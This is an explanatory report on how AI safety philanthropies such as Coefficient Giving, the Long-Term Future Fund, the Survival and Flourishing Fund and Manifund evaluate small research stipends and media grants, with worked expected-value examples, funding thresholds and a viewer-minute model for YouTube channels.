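# Judging grants before their results are known: how AI safety funders assess small research and media grants

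## What makes a grant a good decision before its results are known?

AI safety is a field of research, policy work and public communication that aims to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. Philanthropic funders pay for much of it. Besides supporting established organisations, they give small grants, from a few hundred dollars to a few hundred thousand, to independent researchers, students changing career, writers and film-makers. Funders have to decide on these grants before anyone knows whether the work will succeed, and it usually does not succeed on a large scale. EA Funds, a charitable project that runs several grantmaking funds, told donors to the AI fund it launched in 2026 that most grants would return little or nothing.

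If most grants fail even when a funder chooses well, a list of failures is weak evidence of how well the funder chose. An ex ante judgement of a grant is based on what the funder knew, or could reasonably have found out, when it made the grant. An ex post judgement is based on what happened afterwards, so the same grant can look sensible ex ante and worthless ex post.

### Expected value and the funding bar

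The usual way to judge a grant before its results are known is by its expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, a statement of method by the largest AI safety funder, illustrates this with two grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both have an expected value of 500 deaths prevented, so in principle the organisation has no preference between them. In practice, it considers doubt about its own estimates a reason to lean towards the safer one.

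A small research grant works the same way. Suppose a researcher asks for a stipend of $40,000 to spend some months on a technical problem. The funder sees a 10% chance of a result that it values at $1 million and a 90% chance of nothing. The expected value is

0.10 × $1,000,000 + 0.90 × $0 = $100,000,

or 2.5 times the cost, and the grant will probably fail. A funder that made a hundred such grants would spend $4 million and could expect about ten successes, worth $10 million between them. The $1 million is a valuation and not a sum that anyone will receive: it means that the funder would think $1 million a fair price for the result if it could buy one ready-made. The answer also leans heavily on the 10%. At 4% the stipend would only just be worth its cost.

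A grant's value is its counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens with the grant and what would have happened without it. If there was an even chance that someone else would have paid for the same work, on average half of the $100,000 in value would have come about anyway. The grant then adds $50,000, or 1.25 times its cost, leaving aside what the other funder does with the money it saves.

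A funder should turn down a grant with a good expected return if the same money would do more elsewhere. The funding bar is the lowest expected value per dollar at which a funder will make a grant, and the best other use of the money sets it. The $40,000 stipend, with an expected value of $100,000, clears a bar of 2 because the next-best use of the money would bring $80,000. If the bar were 3, the funder should turn down the same researcher on the same evidence.

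Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* describes a bar, mainly for global health work, under which each dollar granted should do about 2,000 times as much good as giving a dollar to a person who earns $50,000 a year. That is roughly a year of healthy life for every $50. The 2,000 is not comparable with the 2.5 above because the units differ. The bar rises when the funder finds more good opportunities and falls when it has more money to spend.

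The bar for small AI safety grants can change a lot, as it has at the Long-Term Future Fund. Its managers scored applications from −5 to +5 and approved those whose average score passed a threshold. That threshold was 2.0 before November 2022, 2.5 until July 2023, and then 2.9 when donations were short. In a 2023 post for donors, the fund described fictional but representative applications and the budget at which it would fund each one. It would fund a four-month, $40,000 fellowship for a senior contractor at a leading AI safety institution even if it had only $100,000 to spend in six months. It would need a budget of around $10 million to fund a six-month stipend, also of $40,000, for a junior software engineer.

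Some grants succeed well enough to make up for many failures. Funders call these grants hits, and the share of grants that are hits is the hit rate. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, gives an example from Coefficient Giving, where he worked for two and a half years. In 2019 the organisation made a first grant of $250,000 to a students' side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. MATS began with a cohort of five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. It now runs several cohorts a year of about 100 people each, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Some funders accept a high chance of failure on individual grants for the sake of a few hits like this, an approach they call hits-based giving.

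### Good decisions with bad outcomes

Suppose a second researcher also asks for $40,000 and submits an equally attractive proposal, but the method has already failed in a published study that the funder could have found in an hour. The realistic chance of the $1 million result is 1%, so the expected value is $10,000, a quarter of the cost. If the funder misses the study and pays both researchers, there are four possible combinations of decision and outcome.

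| | The work produces the $1 million result | The work produces nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Funding the researcher with a 10% chance | Good decision, good outcome (10% of such grants) | Good decision, bad outcome (90%) |
| Funding the researcher with a 1% chance | Bad decision, good outcome (1%) | Bad decision, bad outcome (99%) |

Both grants are far more likely to fail than succeed, so a single failure is weak evidence of whether the funder chose carefully. A success is better evidence, because the first researcher is ten times as likely to succeed, but a careless funder will sometimes be lucky. Praising that funder's judgement because the work succeeded would be outcome bias if we learn nothing from the success about what the funder could have known beforehand.

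The same reasoning applies to rejections, though their outcomes are even harder to see. A funder with a bar of 2 makes a mistake if it turns away the researcher with a 10% chance. Nine times in ten, the grant would have produced nothing. In the tenth case, the result may never exist without the funding.

People who look back on a failed grant often confuse three questions. The first is whether the decision was reasonable on the evidence the funder had. Given the proposal, the references and the researcher's earlier work, was 10% a sensible estimate, and did it justify $40,000? The second is whether the funder should have sought more evidence. A grantmaker can reason well from limited evidence and still be at fault for not calling someone to learn more. The third is whether the grant did good, meaning its actual counterfactual impact, which the funder may have been unable to foresee. "That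 grant was a mistake" can mean that the answer to any of these questions is no, and the remedy depends on which one. Funders need better estimates if their reasoning was poor, more checking if they had too little evidence, and no change if they were only unlucky.

Funders can also use expected value to decide whether to seek more evidence. In the earlier example of the stipend with a 10% chance and a bar of 2, funding the researcher is worth $20,000 more than the next-best use of the money. Suppose the 10% is an average over two possibilities that look equally likely from the file: the researcher is strong and has a 15% chance, or is weak and has a 5% chance. Suppose also that a few calls to former colleagues would reveal which is true.

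If the researcher turns out to be strong, the stipend is worth $150,000, which is $70,000 more than the alternative. If the researcher turns out to be weak, the stipend is worth $50,000, so the funder puts the money into the alternative, for no gain. The average gain is therefore $35,000 with the calls and $20,000 without them. The calls are worth the difference, $15,000, and the funder should make them only if they cost less than that in staff time. If the calls could not change the decision, they would be worth nothing.

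### The funders

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, draws mainly on the fortune of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Its largest AI safety grant was $160 million for a new alignment research organisation named Resolution, but it also funds individuals' career development and transitions. Its programme for building the field's capacity, which also covers writing, video and audio, makes grants that average around $300,000 and vary widely, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Open call*.

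The Long-Term Future Fund specialised in early-stage projects and individuals. According to EA Funds, it has made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million, and its average grant in the year to March 2023 was $34,600. Most of the examples in its post for donors are stipends, with some grants for travel, courses and translation. In 2026 its managers decided to close it, as they explain in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. They plan to direct about three quarters of the remaining money, some $2.8 million, to existing applications and similar projects. The rest is seed money for the Transformative AI Fund, a successor with a full-time team, which expects its grants to be typically below $150,000.

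The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds, chiefly for the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Evaluators estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at each applicant, and Tallinn decides how much weight to give each evaluator. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists twelve evaluators and $34.33 million in recommendations. Individual recommendations ranged from about $16,000 to just over $2 million, and nearly all were for general support of organisations or research groups. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* counts 89 recipients and puts AI's share of the money at about 86%. For 2026, SFF expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million, with recommendations due in the autumn.

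Manifund is an online platform that publishes its grants and, often, the reasons for them. It gives budgets to regrantors, people who can make grants without a committee's agreement. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants by 22 regrantors, worth $5.1 million in total. In the cycle from spring 2025 to mid-2026, regrantors made 146 grants worth $2.0 million, an average of about $14,000 each. These included $500 for emergency travel to a conference, $85,000 towards a feature film about people gradually losing control to AI, and $200,000 for a research organisation.

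### How much time a grant can get

Few people do this work. Hazell estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants, or perhaps 70 to 90 if programme leaders, advisers and people in adjacent jobs are included. He calls this a low-confidence estimate that took him 20 minutes. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest whose figures are often best guesses, lists 70 AI safety staff at Coefficient Giving alone, so either it counts a wider set of jobs or the two estimates conflict. Any of these figures implies a lot of money per person. If 30 to 60 people direct $1 billion in a year, each is responsible for $17 million to $33 million on average.

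A grantmaker who gave away $20 million a year in $40,000 stipends would have to make 500 grants, about two every working day, and also read the applications they rejected. Grantmakers avoid this by putting most of their money into large grants, which is one reason small grants need their own funds. Those funds are short of time too. The Long-Term Future Fund relied mostly on managers who spent less than half their time on grants, and it received 878 applications in the year to March 2023. One full-time person spending 1,800 hours on those applications alone would have had about two hours for each.

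The same reasoning shows how long the grantmaker should spend on the telephone calls in the example. A grantmaker who completes two stipends a day, each worth $20,000 more than the next-best use of the money, adds $40,000 of value a day. Calls that add $15,000 of value therefore justify about three hours of work. A full day of checking would improve the decision on this researcher, but it would still be a poor use of the day, because other applicants would wait or go without funding.

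Hazell says that at Coefficient Giving he regularly saw proposals that were plausibly above the bar get rejected or wait too long because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. He was writing to persuade people to become grantmakers, so he had a reason to stress the shortage of staff time. Coefficient Giving, which is also hiring, names staff time as its main constraint too. It has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant there now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator.

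### Why the results are hard to score

Results from small AI safety grants arrive slowly, so a funder can't count on learning from them to make up for hasty decisions. A stipend may end after six months with a draft paper, but the funder won't know for years whether the researcher became good at the work. Nobody could have properly judged the 2019 grant to MATS in 2020, for example.

No one can observe a reduction in AI risk directly, either. Coefficient Giving works through an estimate for a $350,000 grant for a portable scanner that detects lead in paint, and most of the steps in that estimate can be checked later: whether regulators validated the scanner, whether they used it, and whether the lead content of paint fell. Funders can also check the early steps of an AI safety grant, such as whether a paper appeared, whether other researchers built on it, and whether a company changed its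 practice. But they can't measure whether those steps made a catastrophe less likely. If no catastrophe comes, the research may have helped, or the danger may have been small all along.

Many of these grants also pay for a person's time rather than a product. The Long-Term Future Fund's representative examples include $7,500 for a physics doctoral student to move into AI safety over four months, and $85,000 for a computer scientist to change research direction after an earlier study grant had brought no substantial results. A published paper would be only part of the return on such a grant. The larger part may be work the person does five years later in a job that another funder pays for, and it is unclear how much of that work should be credited to the original grant.

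Outsiders face a further difficulty because Hazell says many of the most impressive successes he knows of are too sensitive to describe. Funders themselves often lack a written forecast to compare with the result. In 2023 a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund guessed that colleagues made explicit numerical estimates, like the 10% in the example, for 5 to 20% of grants.

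## How do funders decide on a small AI safety research grant?

Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund decided most applications by judgement and recorded the result as a score. When asked about calculations, someone from the fund explained that each manager often handled similar applications, so a new estimate for each one might add little.

In November 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund published fictionalised versions of applications it had narrowly rejected, each based on one to three real ones. In one, a software engineer with seven years' experience at prominent technology companies asked for $50,000 to spend six months taking technical courses, studying the inner workings of a neural network that plays the board game Go, and preparing for interviews at AI safety organisations.

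### From application to score

An application like his had to pass a quick screening first. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues report that between January 2022 and April 2023 the fund accepted 37.4% of all applications and 50.0% of those that passed the screening. The fund therefore rejected roughly a quarter of applications without a full evaluation.

The fund gave each remaining application to one manager, the principal investigator, who weighed its benefits, drawbacks and cost and scored it on the scale from −5 to +5. Other managers could then add scores. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a sister fund also headed by Caleb Parikh, describes the same steps in *Our grantmaking process*. There the principal investigator writes an assessment, and colleagues read it and the application before they score. Colleagues who have read a confident assessment will probably lean towards its conclusion, so three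 scores are less informative than three independent opinions.

If the principal investigator gave the engineer 3.5 and two colleagues gave him 2.5 and 2.0, his average would be 2.67. That would pass the 2.5 threshold that applied until July 2023 but not the later threshold of 2.9.

The Long-Term Future Fund told donors that managers mainly tried to judge how likely an application was to reach the threshold, and that they scored obvious acceptances and rejections less carefully. The scores were not estimates of value per dollar, and a score of +4 did not mean that a project was twice as good as one with +2.

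At the sister fund, approved grants go to reviewers who check matters outside the managers' expertise, especially charity law, and almost all of the grants pass. The whole process could be slow. Zhang (2023), in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, put the median wait at about a month and the average at about two. A colleague estimated in the same discussion that the fund made around 250 grants a year with the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff, which allows about three hours of staff time per application received.

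### What stands in for evidence

The engineer had never done AI safety research, so managers had to infer from his past whether he would be good at it. He had changed career successfully before, helped to run a local effective altruism group and travelled to conferences, which suggested competence and commitment. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund says it is open to people with no experience in the field if something else suggests they may do great work.

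Earlier grants gave managers better evidence, but a decent result did not always earn an applicant another grant. Another applicant on the November 2023 list asked for $50,000 to study the knowledge in language models and build lie detectors for them. Managers considered the researcher's earlier, smaller grant from the fund fairly successful but outside the top 5% of the previous year's output, and they narrowly rejected the new request.

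Managers also considered recommendations but did not simply defer to them. Linch Zhang, a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, described a common borderline case in which a fairly prominent researcher is excited about a student's project but the fund's managers and advisers are not. A mentor has reason to be generous to a student and does not have to compare the project with hundreds of others. Zhang said that signs of deceit or reckless solo action would count against an applicant, as would rumours too minor for a formal investigation. Considering such reports may protect the fund from untrustworthy people who present themselves well, but it can also penalise someone who never hears the rumour and so cannot answer it.

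Managers also looked for a theory of change, an account of how the work would reduce risk. One narrowly rejected applicant wanted $30,000 to write and promote a report for investors in technology firms and chipmakers. The report was meant to persuade investors to press companies for better safety practices, which the companies would then adopt. Any of these steps could fail, but they give a manager much more to question than a proposal to "study alignment" does. For example, a manager could ask whether this applicant, who had worked in responsible investment for three years, knew the right investors.

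Cost matters because the same work at half the price is worth twice as much per dollar. The engineer had asked for half his former salary. In the fund's fictional examples, a theoretical computer scientist in a cheap area who asked for $55,000 for a year would get a grant even if the fund had only $100,000 to spend. An independent researcher in an expensive area who asked for $130,000 for a year was narrowly rejected. Their projects and records also differed, so price was only part of the reason.

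A failed grant can leave the world worse off than no grant at all, whereas an investor in a failed company loses at most the investment. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund worries most about research that speeds up AI progress and about "safety-washing", work that makes a dangerous system look safe. The Long-Term Future Fund promised never to fund a project that it expected to do more harm than good, however much money the fund had.

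### How the bar moves with the money

In mid-2023 EA Funds expected the Long-Term Future Fund to have about $720,000 for the next six months and wanted to raise another $3.84 million. Open Philanthropy offered to give two dollars for every dollar from other donors, up to $3.5 million. While money was short, managers hoped for donations and held on to some applications that would have passed the old threshold. They also tried to interest other funders in them.

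The fund's August 2023 list for donors shows what each additional amount of money would have funded. The table gives one fictional grant from each funding level, and each budget would also cover the grants listed above it.

| Money for six months | Approximate threshold | An added grant |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Above 2.9 | $120,000 for a researcher with a doctorate in machine learning to spend a year on a new way of interpreting models |
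| $5 million | 2.5 | $75,000 for a recent master's graduate to work on safety evaluations with a senior researcher for nine months |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | $11,000 for human ratings in a study of methods for fine-tuning language models |
| $10 million | Below 2.0 | $2,000 for a doctoral student to present a paper that the managers did not consider especially valuable |

Zhang's borderline applicants were students or recent graduates of elite universities who showed some sign of talent and interest but nothing exceptional. He thought the median application of this kind would have just passed the threshold in force before November 2022 and fallen a little short of the next one, so the same proposal could have been funded in October and rejected in December.

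Parikh said in November 2023 that grants just above the funding bar looked much like the published rejections, so the engineer could have learned little about his ability from the fund's refusal.

In such cases, the fund sometimes offered less money than requested. A reader suggested that paying 80% of a request would raise its value per dollar by a quarter, enough for many marginal grants to clear the bar. Parikh replied that the fund did this fairly regularly, but that a 20% cut often looked unattractive once managers considered the applicant's other options. An engineer, for example, might turn down the smaller grant for a better-paid job.

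In 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund published a third list, which mixed narrowly accepted and narrowly rejected applications without labelling them. One application was for $60,000 for six months of work on detecting deception in language models, by a researcher who had published in major machine learning venues. Another was for $6,000, for someone with a full-time industry job to do research at weekends. The applicants' records seem stronger than many on the 2023 lists. But the fund had fictionalised the cases and was using them to ask for donations, so they are weak evidence that the bar had risen again.

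By 2025 applicants faced obstacles besides limited funding. EA Funds had merged with the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity whose staff reviewed the fund managers' recommendations for legal and other risks. After a pause in grantmaking, EA Funds said in its *Evaluation Process Update* that it was giving priority to registered charities in the United States and Britain. Other applicants, including the individuals the Long-Term Future Fund had specialised in funding, were told to expect delays.

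When the Long-Term Future Fund announced its closure in August 2026, Parikh wrote that many of the grants he was most excited about had also created the most legal risk, such as grants to individuals, to companies and for work close to policy. He said he had found himself shaping what he would consider to fit the charity's operations. An application could therefore fail for reasons unrelated to its score. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, the successor is always open to applications, including from individuals.

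### An algorithm that takes turns

With applicants' consent, the fund has sent almost all its existing applications to a new platform, Lightcone Commons, whose first recommendations are expected around 23 October 2026. There, the engineer's application would go through a different procedure, the S-process, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund developed and still uses.

Evaluators in the S-process, whom the Survival and Flourishing Fund calls recommenders, state how much good each further dollar would do for each applicant, rather than voting on whether an application passes. For example, the first $20,000 might let a researcher start work, while the tenth $20,000 might only buy a better computer. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) explained that an algorithm then allocates money for each recommender in turn, giving the next sum to the applicant for whom that recommender thinks it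 would do the most good.

Suppose two recommenders, Ana and Ben, each have $60,000 to allocate in $20,000 steps. They are considering a small research group, a training course and a $40,000 stipend for an engineer. The table shows the value each recommender assigns to a further dollar, in arbitrary units.

| Applicant | Recommender | First $20,000 | Second $20,000 | Third $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
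| Engineer | Ana | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Engineer | Ben | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Research group | Ana | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Research group | Ben | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Training course | Ana | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Training course | Ben | 7 | 6 | 5 |

Ana goes first and gives $20,000 to the engineer, a grant she values at 10. Ben gives his first $20,000 to the research group, which he values at 9. For Ana, a second $20,000 is now worth 6 if it goes to the engineer and 7 if it goes to the group, so she gives it to the group. Ben then gives $20,000 to the course, which he values at 7. In the last round, Ana completes the engineer's stipend and Ben gives the course another $20,000, and each values that grant at 6. Each applicant ends up with $40,000.

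Under the S-process, the engineer gets the full stipend because Ana rates him highly, even though Ben would have given him nothing. At the Long-Term Future Fund, scores of 4 from Ana and 1 from Ben would have averaged 2.5, below the 2023 threshold. The S-process suits projects that a few informed people love and others doubt, but it gives less protection against one recommender's bad judgement.

Jaan Tallinn can limit that risk by weighting each recommender with the same kind of declining curve, so a recommender's first $1 million of suggestions can count for more than their fifth million. He can also adjust the final amounts. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $200,000 for AI Safety Camp, a training programme, entirely on the advice of the three recommenders in its "Freedom Track". The other two tracks recommended nothing, and so did a simulated recommender that averaged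 everyone's values. The fund also recommended $258,000 for the independent researcher John Wentworth, with support from two tracks and the simulated average but nothing from the third track.

Lightcone Commons extends the procedure to several funders. If one funder is willing to give a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they split the first $100,000 in proportion to their total budgets, and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000. With equal budgets, the first would pay $50,000 and the second $100,000. Evaluators normally earn 2% of the money granted on their recommendations, which is $800 for a $40,000 stipend and $20,000 for a $1 million grant. The fee therefore gives them little incentive to spend long on a small application.

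### One person deciding alone

A Manifund regrantor can make a grant without waiting for colleagues' scores to be averaged. A regrantor who already knows the engineer's work could fund him within days. This makes sense for urgent requests, like the $500 for conference travel mentioned earlier, because a committee might not decide in time. But if the regrantor overlooks something, there may be no one else to catch it.

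The Survival and Flourishing Fund combines individual and group decisions. People with their own budgets can make quick "speculation grants" before the recommenders report. In 2025, an application needed approval for one of these grants to be sure of consideration, although recommenders could also whitelist applications themselves. The speculation grant and the later recommendation sometimes differed widely in size. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute received a speculation grant of $235,000 but a later recommendation of only $85,000. PIBBSS, a research organisation, first received $20,000 and then a recommendation of just over $1 million.

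In total, speculation grants exceeded the later recommendations by $0.59 million, while the recommenders endorsed $6.15 million that had already been paid out. This is only mildly reassuring about quick decisions, because the recommenders mostly saw applications that had reached them by first getting a speculation grant, so their review was not an independent check.

Lightcone Commons plans to make the budgets of people who decide alone depend on whether others later support their choices. If a grantor gives a project $10,000 and the project is also allocated money in the next round, the original $10,000 goes back into the grantor's budget, where it can fund more projects. Otherwise, it isn't returned. Lightspeed Grants, a 2023 scheme, adjusted the budgets of its quick decision-makers according to how much value their grants seemed to have produced.

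### Investigation and sign-off at Coefficient Giving

At Coefficient Giving, one person does most of the detailed assessment. Hazell describes reading a proposal, investigating it and writing a recommendation that senior colleagues can support. The investigator can also change the proposal. In the engineer's case, the investigator could fund three months and make funding for the other three conditional on a finished experiment, or ask him to drop the courses and spend longer on research.

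Senior colleagues usually know less about the subject than the investigator. Hazell says a grant can look obviously good to someone who has spent months in a specialist area, but not to a chief executive with many other duties. Part of the investigator's job is to argue for the grant. The approver can catch weak reasoning, but will find it harder to notice a fact the investigator left out.

Investigators also look for projects that nobody has proposed. Hazell quotes a colleague, Jake Mendel, who spends most of his time trying to attract better proposals, for instance by describing research that Coefficient Giving wants to fund or encouraging applicants to be more ambitious. The engineer would probably not have benefited from this, because Coefficient Giving had few staff for small technical grants in 2023. A Long-Term Future Fund manager who also worked at Coefficient Giving estimated that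 only about 10% of the fund's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Coefficient Giving's programmes.

### Are the grantmakers too close to the field?

Critics object that AI safety grantmakers come from a small circle and have little experience in mainstream philanthropy. One critic, who had built an AI policy advocacy group with donors' money, looked through the public biographies of AI safety grantmakers at five major funders. A few had worked for mainstream charities, but he found none who had made grants at a traditional foundation.

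He had previously run public grant competitions for homelessness services, where every application received points under written rules. A housing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many homes as it had promised and up to 3 for enrolling its clients in health insurance. Applicants knew the rules in advance and could see the results afterwards. He wanted AI safety funders to write similar rules and explain any exceptions. Without them, he argued, grantmakers with a research background will end up favouring research and people they know, while believing they are choosing on merit.

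The Long-Term Future Fund deliberately chose people close to the field. Parikh argues that full-time grantmakers spend too little time building organisations or doing technical work to understand either deeply, so the fund relied on part-time managers who did such work for the rest of the week. Zhang likewise thought the fund's next chair should above all have a deep technical background, because a non-technical chair would end up setting a research agenda without understanding it. He acknowledged that ordinary management knowledge is also useful, recalling that one AI safety institute ran much better after its head read *Nonprofit Kit for Dummies*.

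Recruiting outsiders is also risky. A fund manager commenting on the *EA Meta Funding Landscape Report* rejected its suggestion that hiring grantmakers is fairly straightforward. The manager replied that bad decisions are costly, partly because a fund's applicants can include people whom better-informed funders have already turned down.

Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023), an outside assessment, found that the Long-Term Future Fund had strong applicants and a good basic process, and recommended it to donors. It also found that the fund needed to record its reasoning more often and to a higher standard. The review took only about ten researcher-days per organisation, including planning.

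Points would not solve the main difficulty, which is that an AI safety grant has no result comparable to the number of people a housing programme houses, as the critic acknowledged. Awarding points for published papers would favour people who publish a lot. But his case for written reasons does not depend on measurable results. A manager who has to explain in writing why an acquaintance's project scored 3.5 and a stranger's scored 2 may notice that the reasons are weak, and a colleague can check them later.

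Recent changes only partly answer the objection. The Transformative AI Fund has promised quarterly reports that explain representative grants. Loïc Watine, EA Funds' director since January 2026, came from Innovations for Poverty Action, a development research organisation. EA Funds says he led teams there whose work included grantmaking. The head of the AI fund had already run another AI grantmaking programme. Lightcone Commons lets funders bring their own evaluators, but most of those it has named are long-standing figures in AI safety. One reader of the Long-Term Future Fund's closing announcement expected many recipients to be friends and former colleagues of the grantmakers, and thought this was inevitable and acceptable if everyone recognised it.

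### What explicit numbers can do

Coefficient Giving's most developed calculations are for global health and wellbeing, the area its bar of about 2,000 mainly covers. The bar is based on a unit of benefit equal to the good that a dollar does for someone who earns $50,000 a year. Coefficient Giving assumes that a dollar's value is inversely proportional to the recipient's income, so a dollar given to someone who earns $500 counts as 100 units. A year of healthy life counts as about 100,000 units. Dividing 100,000 by 2,000 gives the $50 per healthy year mentioned earlier.

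For the lead scanner, the organisation estimated the probability of each step towards less lead in paint under several scenarios. Its best guess was that the project would reduce the world's lead burden by 0.16%. For $350,000, that would save about 23,000 years of healthy life, worth 2.3 billion units, or about 6,500 units per dollar. The grant would still pass if the best guess were three times too high, which is more useful to know than the exact figure.

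*Cost-Effectiveness* gives no such multiple for AI safety, although Coefficient Giving says that similar principles guide all its work. The funder may also skip the full analysis for grants that are very small or hard to model, and AI safety stipends are usually both.

For training programmes, a model built for the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, uses a unit designed for the field. A quality-adjusted research year is a year of present-day work by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how AI systems withstand deliberately misleading inputs. For each participant, the model calculates

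role × ability × the sum over a career of (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI).

A programme's benefit is the number of research years expected with it minus the number expected without it. In the simplest example, ten undergraduates join a $200,000 programme. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and would then work for 58 years. Without the programme, they would choose topics of no value to safety. The benefit is therefore 10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 expected research years, or 58 per $1 million.

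The full model also allows for differences between people and topics, and for later research being worth less. It gave these results:

| Programme | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|
| Research stipends for undergraduates | 340 |
| One year's funding for a very able research scientist | 170 |
| Student group at a top university | 140 |
| Five years' funding for a very able doctoral student | 35 |
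| Online summer course in AI safety | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship for high-school students | 4.7 |

The table's figures are less certain than they look. The model assumes that the research scientist has ten times average ability and works on a topic ten times as relevant as the standard one. Those two guesses turn one year of work into 100 research years, which discounting reduces to 84. The estimate for undergraduate stipends fell from 18,000 to 340 per $1 million after the last adjustments, which were for productivity, the passage of time and people leaving the field. The modellers called most of their assumptions first-pass guesses and meant the results to support decisions rather than determine them. The model does make it easy for critics to see exactly which guess to challenge.

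A similar calculation for the engineer's six-month stipend fits on a few lines. These inputs are illustrative guesses:

- The stipend raises his chance of a career in AI safety research by 10 percentage points, after allowing for what he would have managed without it.
- Such a career lasts five years.
- Each year is worth $150,000 more to the funder than it costs in salary.
- His research during the six months is worth $10,000.

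The expected value is

0.10 × 5 × $150,000 + $10,000 = $85,000,

or 1.7 times the $50,000 cost. With a bar of 2, the fund would narrowly reject him. If he accepted $40,000 and his chances stayed the same, the return would be 2.1 and he would pass.

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at the best guess.

| Input | Low | Best guess | High | Return at the low and high values |
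|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added chance of a research career | 3% | 10% | 25% | 0.65 to 3.95 |
| Value of a research year above salary | $75,000 | $150,000 | $250,000 | 0.95 to 2.70 |
| Length of career | 3 years | 5 years | 8 years | 1.10 to 2.60 |
| Value of the six months' research | $0 | $10,000 | $30,000 | 1.50 to 2.10 |

The added chance of a research career affects the result most. If it were 12% instead of 10%, the stipend would exactly meet the bar, and no manager can tell a 10% applicant from a 12% one by reading an application. The return is about 0.14 with every input at its low value and 10.6 with every input at its high value. A manager could justify either decision with reasonable numbers, and enthusiasm for an applicant tends to push the guesses up.

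The calculation still helps the manager decide what to check. Even if the six months of research proved worthless, the return would only fall from 1.7 to 1.5, so the manager shouldn't spend most of the evaluation on the details of the Go experiment. It would be better to find out whether the applicant can do research and whether anyone is likely to hire him. A former manager could help with the first question, and an AI safety team that recruits engineers could help with the second.

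## How do funders value videos, books and other media?

AI safety funders have supported YouTube channels, short films, books and, in one case, a $100,000 video game. Most of these come with some count of their audience. Within days of a video's release, a funder can see how many people watched and for how long, and it already knows the cost. By contrast, a funder that pays for an engineer to study for six months has little to count when the grant ends.

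Funders value an audience only because they hope some viewers will come to understand the risks, change career, give money or press their governments to act. Most viewers who do any of these things never write to tell the film-maker.

### Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes

Austin Chen of Manifund wanted better estimates of what videos achieve, because they were among the platform's most popular projects. A regrantor working with him published a method in September 2025. Marcus Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), started with YouTube because the figures were easy to collect and anyone could watch the finished work. His unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

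views × video length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity of message × alignment of message.

Dividing the total by the cost in dollars gives a channel's score. The first three terms add up to the time people spent watching, and the other three are weights that the evaluator chooses:

- Audience quality is 1 for a person picked at random from the world's population. It rises for viewers with more influence, more money or a career decision ahead of them, and Abramovitch expected most values to fall between 1 and 10.
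- Fidelity measures how well a minute of the video conveys something important, compared with a minute of an average video by Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years. An evaluator who would give up four minutes of a video for one minute of Miles should set its fidelity at 0.25.
- Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far the message matches what the evaluator wants people to hear. If you most want viewers to take up AI safety careers, and you value a call to pause AI half as much, a video calling for a pause gets 0.5. A video urging companies to build AI as fast as possible gets −1.

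Suppose 100,000 people start a 15-minute video and watch a third of it on average, for a total of 500,000 viewer-minutes. Weights of 4, 0.5 and 0.8 multiply to 1.6, which gives 800,000 quality-adjusted minutes. If the video cost $10,000, that is 80 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar.

Abramovitch used a script to collect view counts and video lengths from YouTube, and assumed that people watched 33% of each video unless the creator sent him better data. He counted unpaid work as a cost, at the salary the creator could have earned, because otherwise a channel could improve its score by not paying its staff. He subtracted income from advertising and sponsors.

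He concluded that good channels produce 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. For comparison, paying people the world's average wage to watch would buy about 10 unadjusted minutes per dollar, and promoting an existing video on YouTube about 8. A Super Bowl advertisement would also buy about 8, or 24 after an adjustment for its mostly American audience. The estimates for these alternatives exclude the cost of making the video.

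The table gives his cost estimates for six channels. The other columns come from Michael Dickens, a reader who reworked the data for ten channels in the comments on the same Effective Altruism Forum post, *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*. Dickens's combined ranking weights views per dollar and viewer-minutes per dollar equally, and leaves out the quality weights.

| Channel | Estimated cost | Views per dollar | Combined rank out of ten |
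|---|---|---|---|
| AI in Context | $126,000 | 36 | 1 |
| AI Species | $200,000 | 35 | 2 |
| Cognitive Revolution | $750,000, less $500,000 in revenue | 23 | 4 |
| Michaël Trazzi's TikTok account | $24,000 | 217 | 5 |
| Robert Miles | $1 million | 7 | 8 |
| Rational Animations | $4.4 million | 5 | 9 |

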